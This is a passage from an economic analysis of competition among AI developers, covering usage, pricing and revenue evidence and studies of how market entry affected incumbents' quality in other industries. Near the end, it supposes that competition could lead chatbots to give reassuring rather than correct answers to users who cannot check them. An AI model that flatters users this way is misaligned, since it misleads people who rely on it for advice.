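The hotel findings on capacity limits are harder to apply to AI. An incumbent developer that is short of chips is like a full hotel in that it would have turned away some of the entrant's customers anyway, and it loses the chance to raise prices. But Airbnb's hosts added rooms that hotels could never have sold, whereas AI entrants mostly buy or rent chips from the same few suppliers as the incumbents. An entrant that outbids an incumbent for chips also takes away sales the incumbent could have made, and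 a displacement estimate based only on customers' choices would miss those lost sales. Developers can also move chips between training and serving customers, so they rarely face as firm a capacity limit as a full hotel does.

Open-weight developers seem most similar to Craigslist because they earn very little from customers who run a free model on their own machines. For these developers, the incumbents' total loss is a more useful number than the ratio of that loss to the entrants' revenue.

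The hotel study's most useful finding for AI is probably that hotels took a dollar off every room. An incumbent with many customers can lose more from cutting its prices than from customers leaving, and it may cut them before the rival has sold anything, as airlines did on Southwest's routes. How far this applies depends on whether the incumbent has to cut prices for everyone. Hotels had to on nights when every guest saw the same rates. AI developers have some protection, because they can release a smaller, cheaper model for customers who are tempted to leave and keep the price of their best model unchanged.

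## How much revenue new AI developers take from incumbents

No study has yet simulated the AI market without a particular entrant, the way Farronato and Fradkin simulated the hotel market without Airbnb. The closest evidence is usage data from marketplaces that sell many developers' models, which lets economists track customers' usage in the days around a launch. Counts of app users and website visits are weaker evidence, and companies' announcements about their own revenue are weaker still. Nearly all of this evidence compares incumbents with their own earlier performance.

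### Launches on OpenRouter and Azure

Demirer and colleagues examined six successful launches on OpenRouter in 2025. For each launch, they tracked how many tokens the five most popular models at the time processed from 20 days before to 20 days after. They attributed any sudden change in a rival's usage trend on launch day to the launch. This can be wrong if something else affects usage that week, such as a large app joining the platform.

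When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet also took users from 3.7, although many stayed with the older model. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the share of firms using the two leading models fell steeply as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but those two models were almost certainly OpenAI's too.

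A developer loses no revenue when customers switch from its old model to its new one at the same price, and Anthropic charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for 3.7. Anthropic was also already one of the two largest suppliers on OpenRouter, so its launches are poor evidence of how entrants affect incumbents.

Cheap, fast models from Google and xAI are a better test, and they did not visibly reduce the usage of other popular models. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that xAI launched in late August 2025, enlarged the market. It was the only launch after which total usage on the platform jumped well above its trend. But xAI subsidized the model heavily, and users of Roo Code, a popular coding app, got it for free, so the launch may have added many tokens but very little revenue.

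The effect of Gemini 2.0 Flash is harder to interpret, because total usage didn't grow unusually fast after its launch. Either the model brought in too little new business to show against the platform's rapid growth, or it took some of the growth that other models would have had. Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have taken growth from other models, since usage of DeepSeek's and Anthropic's leading models levelled off as its own usage grew.

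Twenty days is also a short time for a business to change supplier. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop on the economics of AI, reports that a surprising number of customers keep using older models on OpenRouter, where switching is easy. Testing a new model may cost more than it seems to, or customers may have built their software around the old one. Such a customer might keep its existing product on Claude and build the next one on Gemini, and Anthropic's loss would only appear months later.

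Usage shares changed a lot over months. The ten most used models of December 2025 had about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens that month, about 30% in September and none in February, before their release. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year. Google's passed 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI then took share from both. These figures don't measure lost revenue, because the market was growing, but they suggest that customers who stay put for three weeks can still switch later.

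### Prices

An entrant can also reduce an incumbent's revenue by forcing it to cut prices, as Southwest did to other airlines. Developers of closed models rarely responded that way on OpenRouter. In an average week, models accounting for 0.9% of closed-model usage changed price, compared with 10.5% for open models. Developers of closed models usually launch a better version at or near the old version's price. The average price customers paid per million input tokens stayed close to $1 throughout 2025, even though the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years.

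Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, but fell back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for why incumbents have kept customers despite the much lower prices of open models. Closed models may be better in ways that tests miss, or buyers may distrust open models because of privacy, weaker brands or poorer customer support.

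Price competition is much stronger among companies that host the same open model. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that charges 10% less handles roughly 11% more tokens. Some of those tokens come from other hosts, so the researchers expect total demand for AI to respond less. If prices across the market fall by 10% and customers buy only 5% more tokens, the industry's revenue falls by 5.5%. Their estimate applies to the short run, though, and firms that find new uses for cheaper AI may buy far more of it after a year or two.

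### Switching between open and proprietary models

If open and proprietary models serve mostly separate customers, a new open model should take little revenue from proprietary developers. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper, estimated how separate these customers are, using 27 weeks of OpenRouter data from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models almost never changed price, so there were few chances to see how customers reacted to price changes. Lisk therefore grouped the 53 models into 20 products, such as one developer's flagship models or its cheap ones. A product's average price varies more, partly because customers switch between the models in it.

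Lisk found that when one product's price rises by 10%, usage of another product in the same group (open or proprietary) rises by about 1.3% on average, while usage of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.1%. The first effect is about 15 times the second, and at least 10 times according to Lisk's tests.

The estimates also imply a diversion ratio. If an open model with a fifth of all open-model usage disappeared, about 78% of its tokens would go to other open models, 9% would go to proprietary ones, and 12% would leave OpenRouter. The open model therefore displaces few proprietary tokens, but those tokens cost roughly eight to ten times as much, so each dollar spent on the open model could reduce proprietary developers' revenue by between 70 and 95 cents. This range is probably too high in one respect, because it assumes that customers would buy just as many tokens at the higher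 price. But it also leaves out any price cuts that the open model forced, which would add to the loss.

Lisk had to assume how much AI usage takes place outside OpenRouter, and set it equal to usage on the platform. This assumption barely affects the ratio of 15, but it does affect the estimate of how much a product's usage falls when its price rises. In the main estimate, a 10% price rise reduces a seller's usage by less than 8%. The seller could then raise its revenue by charging more, so either developers were deliberately giving up revenue to win customers or the estimate understates the drop in usage. Assuming less usage outside OpenRouter raises the estimated drop to 11%.

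The real dividing line could also be price. Most open models are cheap, and Lisk's model has only two groups, so it can't distinguish customers who insist on an open model from those who just want a low price. If price is the dividing line, an entrant selling a cheap proprietary model could take a lot of business from open ones.

### DeepSeek's arrival in 2025

DeepSeek, an open-weight developer, released R1 in January 2025. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, tracked visits to American and Chinese chatbot websites from 135 countries. In the two months after the release, visits to Chinese sites rose by 460% and their share of the total went from 3% to 13%, while visits to American sites kept growing.

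Together these figures imply that American sites' traffic grew by about 16% over those two months. That is about the average two-month growth between April 2024 and August 2025, so there is no sign of a slowdown. However, the published shares are rounded, and they fit anything from a small fall to growth of a third. By August 2025, American sites had 93% of visits again, so Chinese developers had lost most of the share they gained.

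DeepSeek's Chinese rivals also kept growing, which Wang and Siler-Evans interpret as evidence that DeepSeek didn't take traffic from them. But when traffic is rising for everyone, a site can lose users to DeepSeek and still grow. The evidence for American sites is also limited, because it only compares their traffic with their own earlier traffic.

Website visits also don't capture two ways R1 could have hurt incumbents. Businesses can run R1 on their own computers or a cloud service without visiting DeepSeek's site, and R1 could have forced incumbents to lower their prices. Shareholders evidently worried about something of the kind. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) compared American companies' share prices after the release with the prices predicted by a standard model of stock returns, which serve as an estimated counterfactual. Shares of AI providers and their hardware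 suppliers lost 4.6% more than predicted over six trading days. Shares of firms that had often talked about generative AI in their earnings calls, and so were likely customers for a cheap model, did about 1.2% better than those of firms that hadn't.

The 4.6% figure is hard to apply to AI developers because it combines them with chipmakers such as Nvidia, which lost about $600 billion in value in a single day. It excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't publicly traded. It also reflects investors' guesses about the future, and if they thought cheap models would reduce spending on chips, they were wrong about the next two years. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology firms expected to spend $260 billion more on capital investment in 2026 than they had in 2025.

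### Consumer apps

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, uses data from the research firm Sensor Tower on the mobile apps of seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. In the 30 days after each of 15 major launches, total daily users across all the apps rose by 13.7% on average, and total revenue rose by 12%. ChatGPT's users grew when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude's grew when OpenAI released o3. Over the whole period, ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89% to 79%, but its own users rose from 122 million to 392 million.

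Cohen and colleagues say that the idea of a zero-sum AI war appears to be incorrect, and that the pattern should reassure a company worried about a competitor's launch. They acknowledge that they can't show the launches caused the growth, and their own growth figures suggest that the launches mostly didn't. If 15 launches had each added 13.7% to the market, it would have grown nearly sevenfold, but it grew less than fourfold. Many launches came close together, so the 30-day periods after them overlapped and the study counted the same new users more than once. The market was also growing so fast that a month of growth would have followed almost any date.

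Even if every launch expanded the market, ChatGPT could have lost users to competitors. Its rivals had about 107 million daily users between them in December 2025. OpenAI lost anywhere from none to all of these users, depending on how many would otherwise have used ChatGPT. At the upper end, ChatGPT would have had almost 500 million daily users without competitors, instead of 392 million. Its growth from 122 million to 392 million is consistent with any loss in this range, so it doesn't show how many users competitors took.

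The lost revenue would have been modest, at least in the apps. ChatGPT earned about $9 per user per year on mobile, because more than 90% of its users paid nothing, so 107 million extra users would have brought in under $1 billion a year. Revenue per user also varies among rivals. Claude had about 2.5 million daily users, one twenty-fifth as many as Gemini, but its app earned 61% more than Gemini's. An entrant that attracts a few million professionals can take more revenue from an incumbent than one that attracts tens of millions of casual users.

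Surveys give some idea of which users of rival assistants would otherwise have used ChatGPT. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of members of online technology communities. Of 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 came from ChatGPT, as did 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini. These samples are tiny. Most early users also started with ChatGPT because it came first, so almost any rival would have drawn its switchers from there. The survey also doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT gained over the same period.

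In one survey, 82% of respondents used two or more AI assistants, but they were enthusiasts, and using an assistant occasionally is different from relying on it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users, weighted to represent all adults who use AI assistants. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58%, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%.

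For coding, however, Claude was the first choice of 33% and ChatGPT of 39%. OpenAI's consumer losses to Anthropic were therefore probably concentrated in coding, a valuable activity. A survey that asks people only which assistant they use most would miss these losses, because someone who moves their coding to Claude may cancel a ChatGPT subscription but keep using the free version for other tasks.

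### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI was on course for $25 billion in revenue that year and Anthropic for $19 billion, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip*. By December, Anthropic was earning more. The best evidence on how that happened comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software and can see which AI companies its business customers pay. Among companies buying AI tools for the first time, OpenAI received 60% of spending in early December 2025, but by mid-March 2026 Anthropic received more than 73%.

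First-time buyers have no contract to cancel, so OpenAI lost these sales without losing any customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reports that the share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI barely changed over the year to April 2026, while the share paying Anthropic quadrupled. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) gives the figures for May and July, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), gives those for October.

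| Share of Ramp's customers in 2026 | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Pay for any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | |
| May | 41% | 39% | |
| July | almost 44% | around 40% | nearly 56% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% |

Both companies rose nearly seven points between April and May, probably because Ramp changed how it counts, so the later figures aren't comparable with April's. From May to October, Anthropic gained almost four points and OpenAI less than two.

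Many of these businesses pay both companies. In October, the percentages of businesses paying each company added up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both. That minimum is half of the businesses buying AI and nearly two thirds of Anthropic's customers. A business that already pays two developers can move work between them without signing a new contract.

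Kitson correctly concludes that both companies can grow while they compete, because the share of businesses paying for AI is rising. OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly doubled between March and September, but that growth doesn't show how much revenue Anthropic took from it. If Anthropic's annualized revenue is $50 billion, the same as OpenAI's, and its displacement rate (the share of its revenue that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI) is 0.2, OpenAI would have had about $60 billion without it. At a rate of 0.8, OpenAI would have had $90 billion. The published figures are consistent with either rate.

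Other evidence makes a very low rate unlikely. Anthropic's strength is in coding, where OpenAI sells a close substitute. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and at least half of the businesses buying AI already had accounts with both companies. But coding agents were new, and some engineering teams might have spent far less on AI if Anthropic hadn't built a good one. OpenAI would also have needed the chips to serve the extra customers.

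Ramp's data also leave out large corporations that use other expense systems, and its customers are mostly American, many of them technology companies. The table counts how many businesses pay a developer, so a firm that spends $20 a month counts as much as one that spends $20 million. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the money that Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, so an entrant that wins a few of these firms can take more revenue than one that wins thousands of ordinary ones.

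### Why OpenAI's revenue stopped growing

OpenAI's annualized revenue stalled at about $50 billion between the end of September and the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times. The November figure was nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast, which implies a forecast of around $62 billion.

Measuring business stealing requires an estimate of what OpenAI would have earned without rivals. OpenAI's forecast presumably allowed for some competition, because the company already knew about Anthropic and Google. The $12 billion shortfall therefore measures how far results fell short of OpenAI's expectations, and could be larger or smaller than the amount rivals took.

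People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the main cause of OpenAI's stagnating revenue growth was the poor reception of GPT-6.2, its newest model. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an early tester who hated parts of the model and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. A developer with a weak model loses sales mainly because customers can buy a better one. If OpenAI had been the only seller, most of the people disappointed by GPT-6.2 would have kept using GPT-6, which sold well in September. The effect of the weak release therefore can't be fully separated from the effect of competition.

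Forlini also points to new rivals, but Google's Neon came out in late November and Amazon's Ergo in December, too late to explain a plateau that began at the end of September. They are more of a threat to the next quarter's revenue.

Ramp's October data are more useful because they cover a month of the plateau and include OpenAI's main competitor. Businesses' spending on tokens from OpenAI rose by 2.1% that month, while spending on tokens from Anthropic rose by only 0.5%. If OpenAI had plateaued because customers were leaving for Anthropic, Anthropic should have grown faster. Spending on AI as a whole rose by 1.65%, so growth had slowed across the market.

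Falling prices are the most likely reason for the slowdown among businesses. The average price of a million tokens dropped by 21% in a month. If OpenAI's tokens got cheaper at the same rate, its customers used about 29% more of them in October and paid only 2.1% more. That fits Demirer and colleagues' expectation that in the short run customers won't buy enough extra tokens to make up for a large price cut. The price drop is a change from the spring, when The Decoder reported that OpenAI had raised prices by up to 92% with GPT-5.5 and that Anthropic's newest model cost more than the one before.

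A shift to cheaper models doesn't seem to explain the fall in average prices, since the most expensive models' share of spending rose from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October. Kharazian expects new entrants to push prices down faster. One of them is SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company that now makes Grok. The share of Ramp's customers paying it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. Entrants may therefore be reducing OpenAI's revenue more through lower prices than through lost customers. It is unknown how much of the price drop would have happened anyway, since the cost of running a model of a given ability falls every year.

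Price cuts by business suppliers can't explain the whole shortfall. The Journal reported that consumers had also spent less than OpenAI expected, and they mostly pay a fixed monthly subscription regardless of token prices. Anthropic is also a minor competitor for ordinary consumers. The disappointing model is a better explanation for the consumer shortfall, or perhaps OpenAI had already signed up most of the people willing to pay. Ramp's November figures should help settle the question for business customers, but no public data cover consumers equally well.

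The size of the plateau also depends on how OpenAI calculates annualized revenue. According to the Journal, OpenAI adds revenue from current subscriptions to a full-year projection of customers' recent usage. It declined to explain its method to Forlini, who notes that some companies project a whole year from one day. A company that does this could make a flat quarter look like growth by choosing a day with high revenue, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's announced figures are only roughly comparable.

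### Whether lost revenue slows an incumbent

Losing revenue to entrants doesn't necessarily reduce an incumbent's research, because much of the money comes from investors. Forlini cites a report in The Information that OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $25 billion in the spring to $50 billion in the autumn, so it probably took in between $30 billion and $40 billion over the year. Investors therefore paid for more than half of its spending. A shortfall of $12 billion a year is large, but OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September and could cover it for years.

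OpenAI's computing commitments are a bigger problem. It has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its annualized revenue of about $50 billion. If revenue stayed at that level and all of it went to computing, OpenAI would still be short by about $138 billion a year and would use up its entire balance sheet in less than a year. It signed these contracts expecting to grow very quickly, so it could withstand two months of flat revenue but not two years.

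These commitments also delay the effect of lost revenue on research. OpenAI can't easily cut spending on computing it has already promised to buy, so a loss of sales would first affect what it can still change, such as new hiring or the next round of contracts. Part of the computing will go to serving customers, so an incumbent that loses customers has spare chips. It can use them for research unless it needs the money they were supposed to earn.

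Lost revenue probably matters most because it lowers what investors will pay, since they are paying for expected growth. OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times its annualized revenue, so at that ratio every $1 billion of annual sales it loses to a competitor would cut its value by $25 billion. The company has reduced both the size of its latest funding round and its target valuation. Forlini, citing the Financial Times, says it was struggling to raise the $20 billion it still wanted, and suggests slower revenue growth as one possible reason.

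The lower valuation does little harm. To raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, OpenAI has to sell 1.6% of the company, and at $1 trillion it would have to sell 2%. A shortage of investors willing to buy near those valuations could slow its research, though. OpenAI's sales may not be the cause, since investors had become nervous about AI companies in general. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. Some of that money, though no one has measured how much, might otherwise have gone to OpenAI, in which case the entrant competed with the incumbent for investors as well as customers.

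OpenAI has already begun responding to the competition. In March, Axios reported that the company was considering focusing on business customers and putting less emphasis on video generators, browsers and devices. That would redirect research spending without necessarily reducing it. OpenAI also earns money from advertising, which it said reached $3 billion in annualized revenue within a year of launch.

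Other incumbents depend much less on AI revenue. Google earns more than $260 billion a year from advertising, while Cohen and colleagues estimate that the Gemini app earns about 60 cents per user per year. If an entrant took all of Gemini's paying subscribers, Google could continue its research as before. It would worry much more about people asking a rival's chatbot the questions they used to type into Google's search engine.

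OpenAI and Anthropic have no such business to fall back on. Most of their revenue on Ramp comes from 1% of businesses, largely technology and finance companies funded by venture capital. If investors lose confidence in AI, these customers could cut their spending just as the developers find it harder to raise money. Either company could then lose far more revenue than any entrant has taken from it.

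## How entry changed incumbents' quality in other industries

An incumbent that loses revenue to an entrant has less money for research, but it may also have a stronger reason to spend what it has. Economists have long disagreed about which effect is larger. As Goettler and Gordon (2011) recount in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Joseph Schumpeter linked innovation to concentrated markets in 1942, and Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite in 1962. Studies that compare many industries have found mixed support for both views, so evidence from single industries is more useful.

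### Why theory gives no single answer

Both arguments hold in the market from the first section, where the price is 12 minus the quantity sold. Suppose research could produce a version of the product worth $12 more to every buyer, so that the price becomes 24 minus the quantity sold.

| Sellers | Revenue of the firm before its research | Revenue after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36 | $144 | $108 |
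| 2, and the rival can't copy the new version | $16 | $144 | $128 |
| 2, and the rival copies it at once | $16 | $64 | $48 |

A single seller gains less from an innovation than a firm whose rival can't copy it, because more of the new revenue replaces revenue it was already earning. Arrow argued that this replacement effect gives monopolists weak reasons to innovate. Schumpeter argued that expected profit pays for research, and that a rival that copies quickly takes that profit away. For example, research that costs $120 might be worthwhile only for the firm whose rival can't copy, while research that costs $80 might also be worthwhile for the single seller but not for the firm whose rival copies.

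In 2005, the economist Philippe Aghion and his coauthors combined the two arguments. When competition is weak, rivals with equally good products earn comfortable profits and have little reason to get ahead. Stronger competition cuts those profits, so each firm tries harder to get ahead with a better product. Beyond some point, though, equal rivals don't stay equal for long, and most industries end up with a leader and a laggard. The laggard then does less research, because catching up would only return it to a price war. Innovation therefore rises with competition and then falls, forming an upside-down U on a graph. The team found this pattern in British patent data, and the curve was steeper in industries where rivals were evenly matched.

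The effect of competition on innovation also depends on how competition increases. Goettler and Gordon cite a 2008 model by Xavier Vives in which firms innovate less when they have more competitors but innovate more when their products become closer substitutes. An entrant usually changes both the number of competitors and how closely their products substitute for each other.

### British firms near the frontier and far behind it

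The best evidence that entry spurs innovation comes from Britain. Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, followed 5,161 domestic establishments in 180 industries from 1987 to 1993. They measured entry as the share of an industry's workers employed by foreign firms that had just opened their first site there. They measured each industry's distance from the technological frontier by comparing its output per worker with that of its American counterpart.

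Foreign firms choose where to enter and may avoid industries whose local firms are improving quickly, so a simple correlation would mislead. Aghion and colleagues therefore used only the variation in entry that policy reforms could explain. The reforms, which included the European Single Market, Margaret Thatcher's privatizations and interventions by the British competition authorities, made entry easier in some industries than in others. If the reforms affected incumbents only through entry, this method shows much better than a before-and-after study what would have happened without the entrants. The researchers controlled for the most likely other effects of the reforms, which were changes in imports and in competition among existing firms.

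A typical increase in foreign entry, equal to half a percentage point of industry employment, raised incumbents' later productivity growth by 2 percentage points in industries with productivity near the American level. It raised growth by 0.7 points in the median industry and lowered it by 0.6 points in industries far behind. These effects are large, since average growth was only about 1% a year. Incumbents near the American level could survive a strong entrant by improving, while those far behind could expect to lose even if they improved.

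Incumbents can also raise productivity by copying an entrant's methods, and a firm can get more output from each worker without improving its products. The researchers therefore also counted the US patents of 174 firms listed in London. Patents followed the same pattern, which suggests that much of the effect was innovation.

New British firms, by contrast, had no detectable effect on incumbents' productivity or patents. Most started small and well behind the best technology. In the study's theory, an entrant one step behind the frontier encourages incumbents in the middle to innovate, discourages those furthest behind and hardly affects the leaders. An entrant two or more steps behind has no effect on any incumbent.

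### Intel without AMD

From 1993 to 2004, Intel and AMD sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers. Benchmark tests measured the speed of each new chip, so quality was unusually easy to track. To estimate what would have happened without AMD, Goettler and Gordon built a model of how the two firms set prices and invest, and of when people decide to upgrade. They chose its parameters to match the market's average prices, rates of improvement and similar figures, then ran it with AMD removed.

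In a simulation where Intel has no competitor, its chips improve 4.2% faster but cost 50% more, and buyers are worse off by $12 billion a year. Intel spends about $1.7 billion a quarter on research, twice what it and its competitor spend together when both are in the market.

The reason is that processors don't wear out. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases were replacements, so a monopolist would have sold mostly to people who already owned a chip and would buy another only if it was much better. Without a rival, it could also have charged more for the improvement. If Intel had faced an exact copy of itself instead of the weaker AMD, the industry would have innovated about 16% more slowly, because price competition would have left less to gain from a better chip.

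The finding that competition slows innovation reverses under several conditions. If enough buyers are purchasing their first computer, the monopolist no longer depends on upgrades and innovates more slowly. Two firms also innovate faster than one if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. Competition speeds up innovation only if firms can learn from each other, but not too easily. If the laggard can learn nothing from the leader, it eventually gives up and the leader slows down. If learning is too easy, neither firm gains much from being ahead.

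In the model, innovation was fastest, 4.8% above the actual rate, with AMD shut out of half the market. Buyers did best with AMD shut out of 40%, though their gain was small. These differences are modest for a model with so many assumptions. If firms are assumed to set prices without considering how today's sales affect later upgrades, the two firms innovate faster than the monopolist rather than slower. The conclusion that prices would rise without AMD is much safer.

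### Full shelves and late flights

*Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (Matsa, 2011) used the records behind the US Consumer Price Index to track how often supermarkets ran out of goods. Stores that faced more competition ran out less often, and competition from Walmart reduced shortfalls at large chains by about a third. Matsa attributes this to the risk of losing customers, who notice empty shelves immediately and can often shop elsewhere.

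Supermarkets seem to have competed with Walmart more on stock than on price. *The Competitive Effects of Entry*, which covers eleven years of Walmart openings, finds that a Walmart within a mile cut an incumbent supermarket's revenue by 16% but did not affect its prices.

*The Causal Effect of Competition on Prices and Quality*, by Busso and Galiani, reports an experiment in the Dominican Republic that randomly assigned 61 new shops among 72 markets serving people on a cash-benefit programme. Six months later, prices had fallen by 2–6%, self-reported service quality had improved, and the existing shops had lost some of their customers. Because the shops were assigned at random, the markets without new shops show what would have happened without entry. Almost no other study of entry has such a comparison, and no study of AI developers does.

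Incumbents need money to respond in this way. Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5* describes related work by Matsa linking heavy borrowing by supermarkets to emptier shelves. A chain already deep in debt when Walmart takes a sixth of its sales may spend less on stock, even though its customers can now switch stores more easily.

Prince and Simon (2014), in *Do Incumbents Improve Service Quality in Response to Entry?*, found that incumbent airlines' flights became less punctual when Southwest entered their routes, and even when it only threatened to. According to Dawn (2014), the share of incumbents' flights that arrived at least 15 minutes late rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points in the first year after Southwest's entry.

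Incumbents may have become less punctual because they were cutting costs. Goolsbee and Syverson found that incumbents lowered fares on routes Southwest threatened to enter, and airlines that expect a price war may save money by leaving less slack in their schedules. Another explanation is that incumbents were differentiating themselves from Southwest. It was cheap but also one of the most punctual airlines, so incumbents may have decided not to compete for passengers who cared most about arriving on time. An earlier version of Prince and Simon's paper favoured differentiation. In the published version, they call their tests on other airlines inconclusive, though punctuality fell only when the entrant was a low-cost carrier.

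Another study, *Product Quality Choices and Competition* (2019), reports that large network airlines facing low-cost rivals fitted fewer seats into their planes and offered more first-class and business-class seating. An airline that cared only about cutting costs would have added seats. Together the two studies suggest that incumbents became less punctual, where Southwest was hard to beat, and more comfortable, where it was easy to beat. A researcher who measured only punctuality or only comfort would therefore be wrong about the direction of the effect on the other.

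### Who pays for a credit rating

Shoppers and airline passengers pay for the quality they get, but investors use credit ratings, which grade how likely a company is to repay its debts, for free. The companies being rated pay for them, and they want high ratings, whereas investors want accurate ones. The agencies used to charge investors, but they switched to charging the companies in the early 1970s, around the time photocopying became cheap.

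Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating business until Fitch, a much smaller agency, expanded through mergers and new business from the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its growth varied by industry. In real estate, its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while in most of transport it rose only from 12% to 15%. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this variation to test whether the incumbents' ratings changed more in industries where Fitch grew more.

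The ratings incumbents issued rose as Fitch's market share grew. A 14-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after adjusting for permanent differences between companies and changes in their finances. Ratings also became less closely related to the interest investors demanded.

The most worrying result is that the incumbent's ratings predicted default much less well where Fitch's share was high. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that the incumbent rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

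Becker and Milbourn think the most likely cause is the one Klein and Leffler describe, that incumbents expected less future profit and so had less reason to protect their reputations. Feedback on ratings is also slow, because agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they fall due. Competition had the largest effect on the ratings of heavily indebted companies, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

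Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate almost every publicly issued American corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't avoid a bad rating by going elsewhere. This largely rules out another explanation, that companies shopped around for the most lenient agency.

But the evidence for inflated ratings is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. Becker and Milbourn had controlled for fixed differences between industries, and had also tried predicting Fitch's later share from its 1995 share alone, so that later events couldn't drive the result. It is hard to say which approach is better. Even if ratings didn't rise, that wouldn't by itself explain why they became worse at predicting defaults.

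Competition doesn't always make assessments of companies worse. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurers' ratings, which became more informative when Standard & Poor's entered against a single incumbent, A.M. Best. Another study they cite found that competition had good effects on stock analysts. Investors who use the analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly and find out within months whether they were right.

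### Scientists who rush to be first

Competition can lower quality if the reward goes to whoever finishes first, even when quality is easy to measure. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, and scientists can't easily fake these scores.

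In their model, a scientist decides how long to keep improving a result while rivals may publish the same one. A scientist who is beaten loses some of the credit, but not all of it. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that projects that come second are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and get 21% fewer citations. Suppose another month of work would bring a paper 5% more citations. If the chance that a rival publishes during that month is 10%, waiting is worth it. If it is 30%, the expected loss is slightly larger than the gain, so the scientist should publish now. The most important proteins attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush work on these the most.

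Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about a protein in advance to predict how many citations its structure would get, then compared proteins near the top and bottom of that ranking. Proteins near the top were 60% more likely to be part of a race. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

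Hill and Stein tested whether structures of important proteins were of lower quality because those proteins are harder to study. Controlling for difficulty changed the results little. They then looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about a fifth of their structures appear in journals. If difficulty were the explanation, quality should have dropped just as much when these groups studied important proteins, but the drop was smaller. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they randomly varied how much competition scientists thought they faced. Those who expected more competition planned to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

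Later teams produced good structures for most of these proteins, so the main cost was doing the work twice, which Hill and Stein estimate at $1.5–8.8 billion since 1971. The rivals in these races are often established labs rather than entrants, but the study is the closest real-world test of the race models' claim that having a rival leads people to skip precautions.

### Which of these cases resemble AI

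Coding assistants are most like supermarkets, because programmers often see within minutes whether the code works and can try a rival's product the same day. An entrant with a good coding model should therefore push incumbents to improve theirs. The comparison is weaker for businesses that have built software around one model, since many keep using it long after better ones appear.

Chatbot advice is closer to a credit rating. Someone who asks about a contract or a medical symptom often can't check the answer and may prefer a reassuring one, much as a company prefers a high rating. Competition for such users could reward pleasing answers over correct ones, particularly in a free product funded by advertising. But chatbot users want the truth more than rated companies do, and they sometimes discover a mistake within days.

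In Klein and Leffler's model, market growth gives firms more reason to protect their reputations. Becker and Milbourn point out that a temporary boom can weaken that incentive, because the profit from careless work is then large compared with what the firm expects to earn later. An AI developer that expects a competitor to overtake it within a year may see its own success as that kind of boom.

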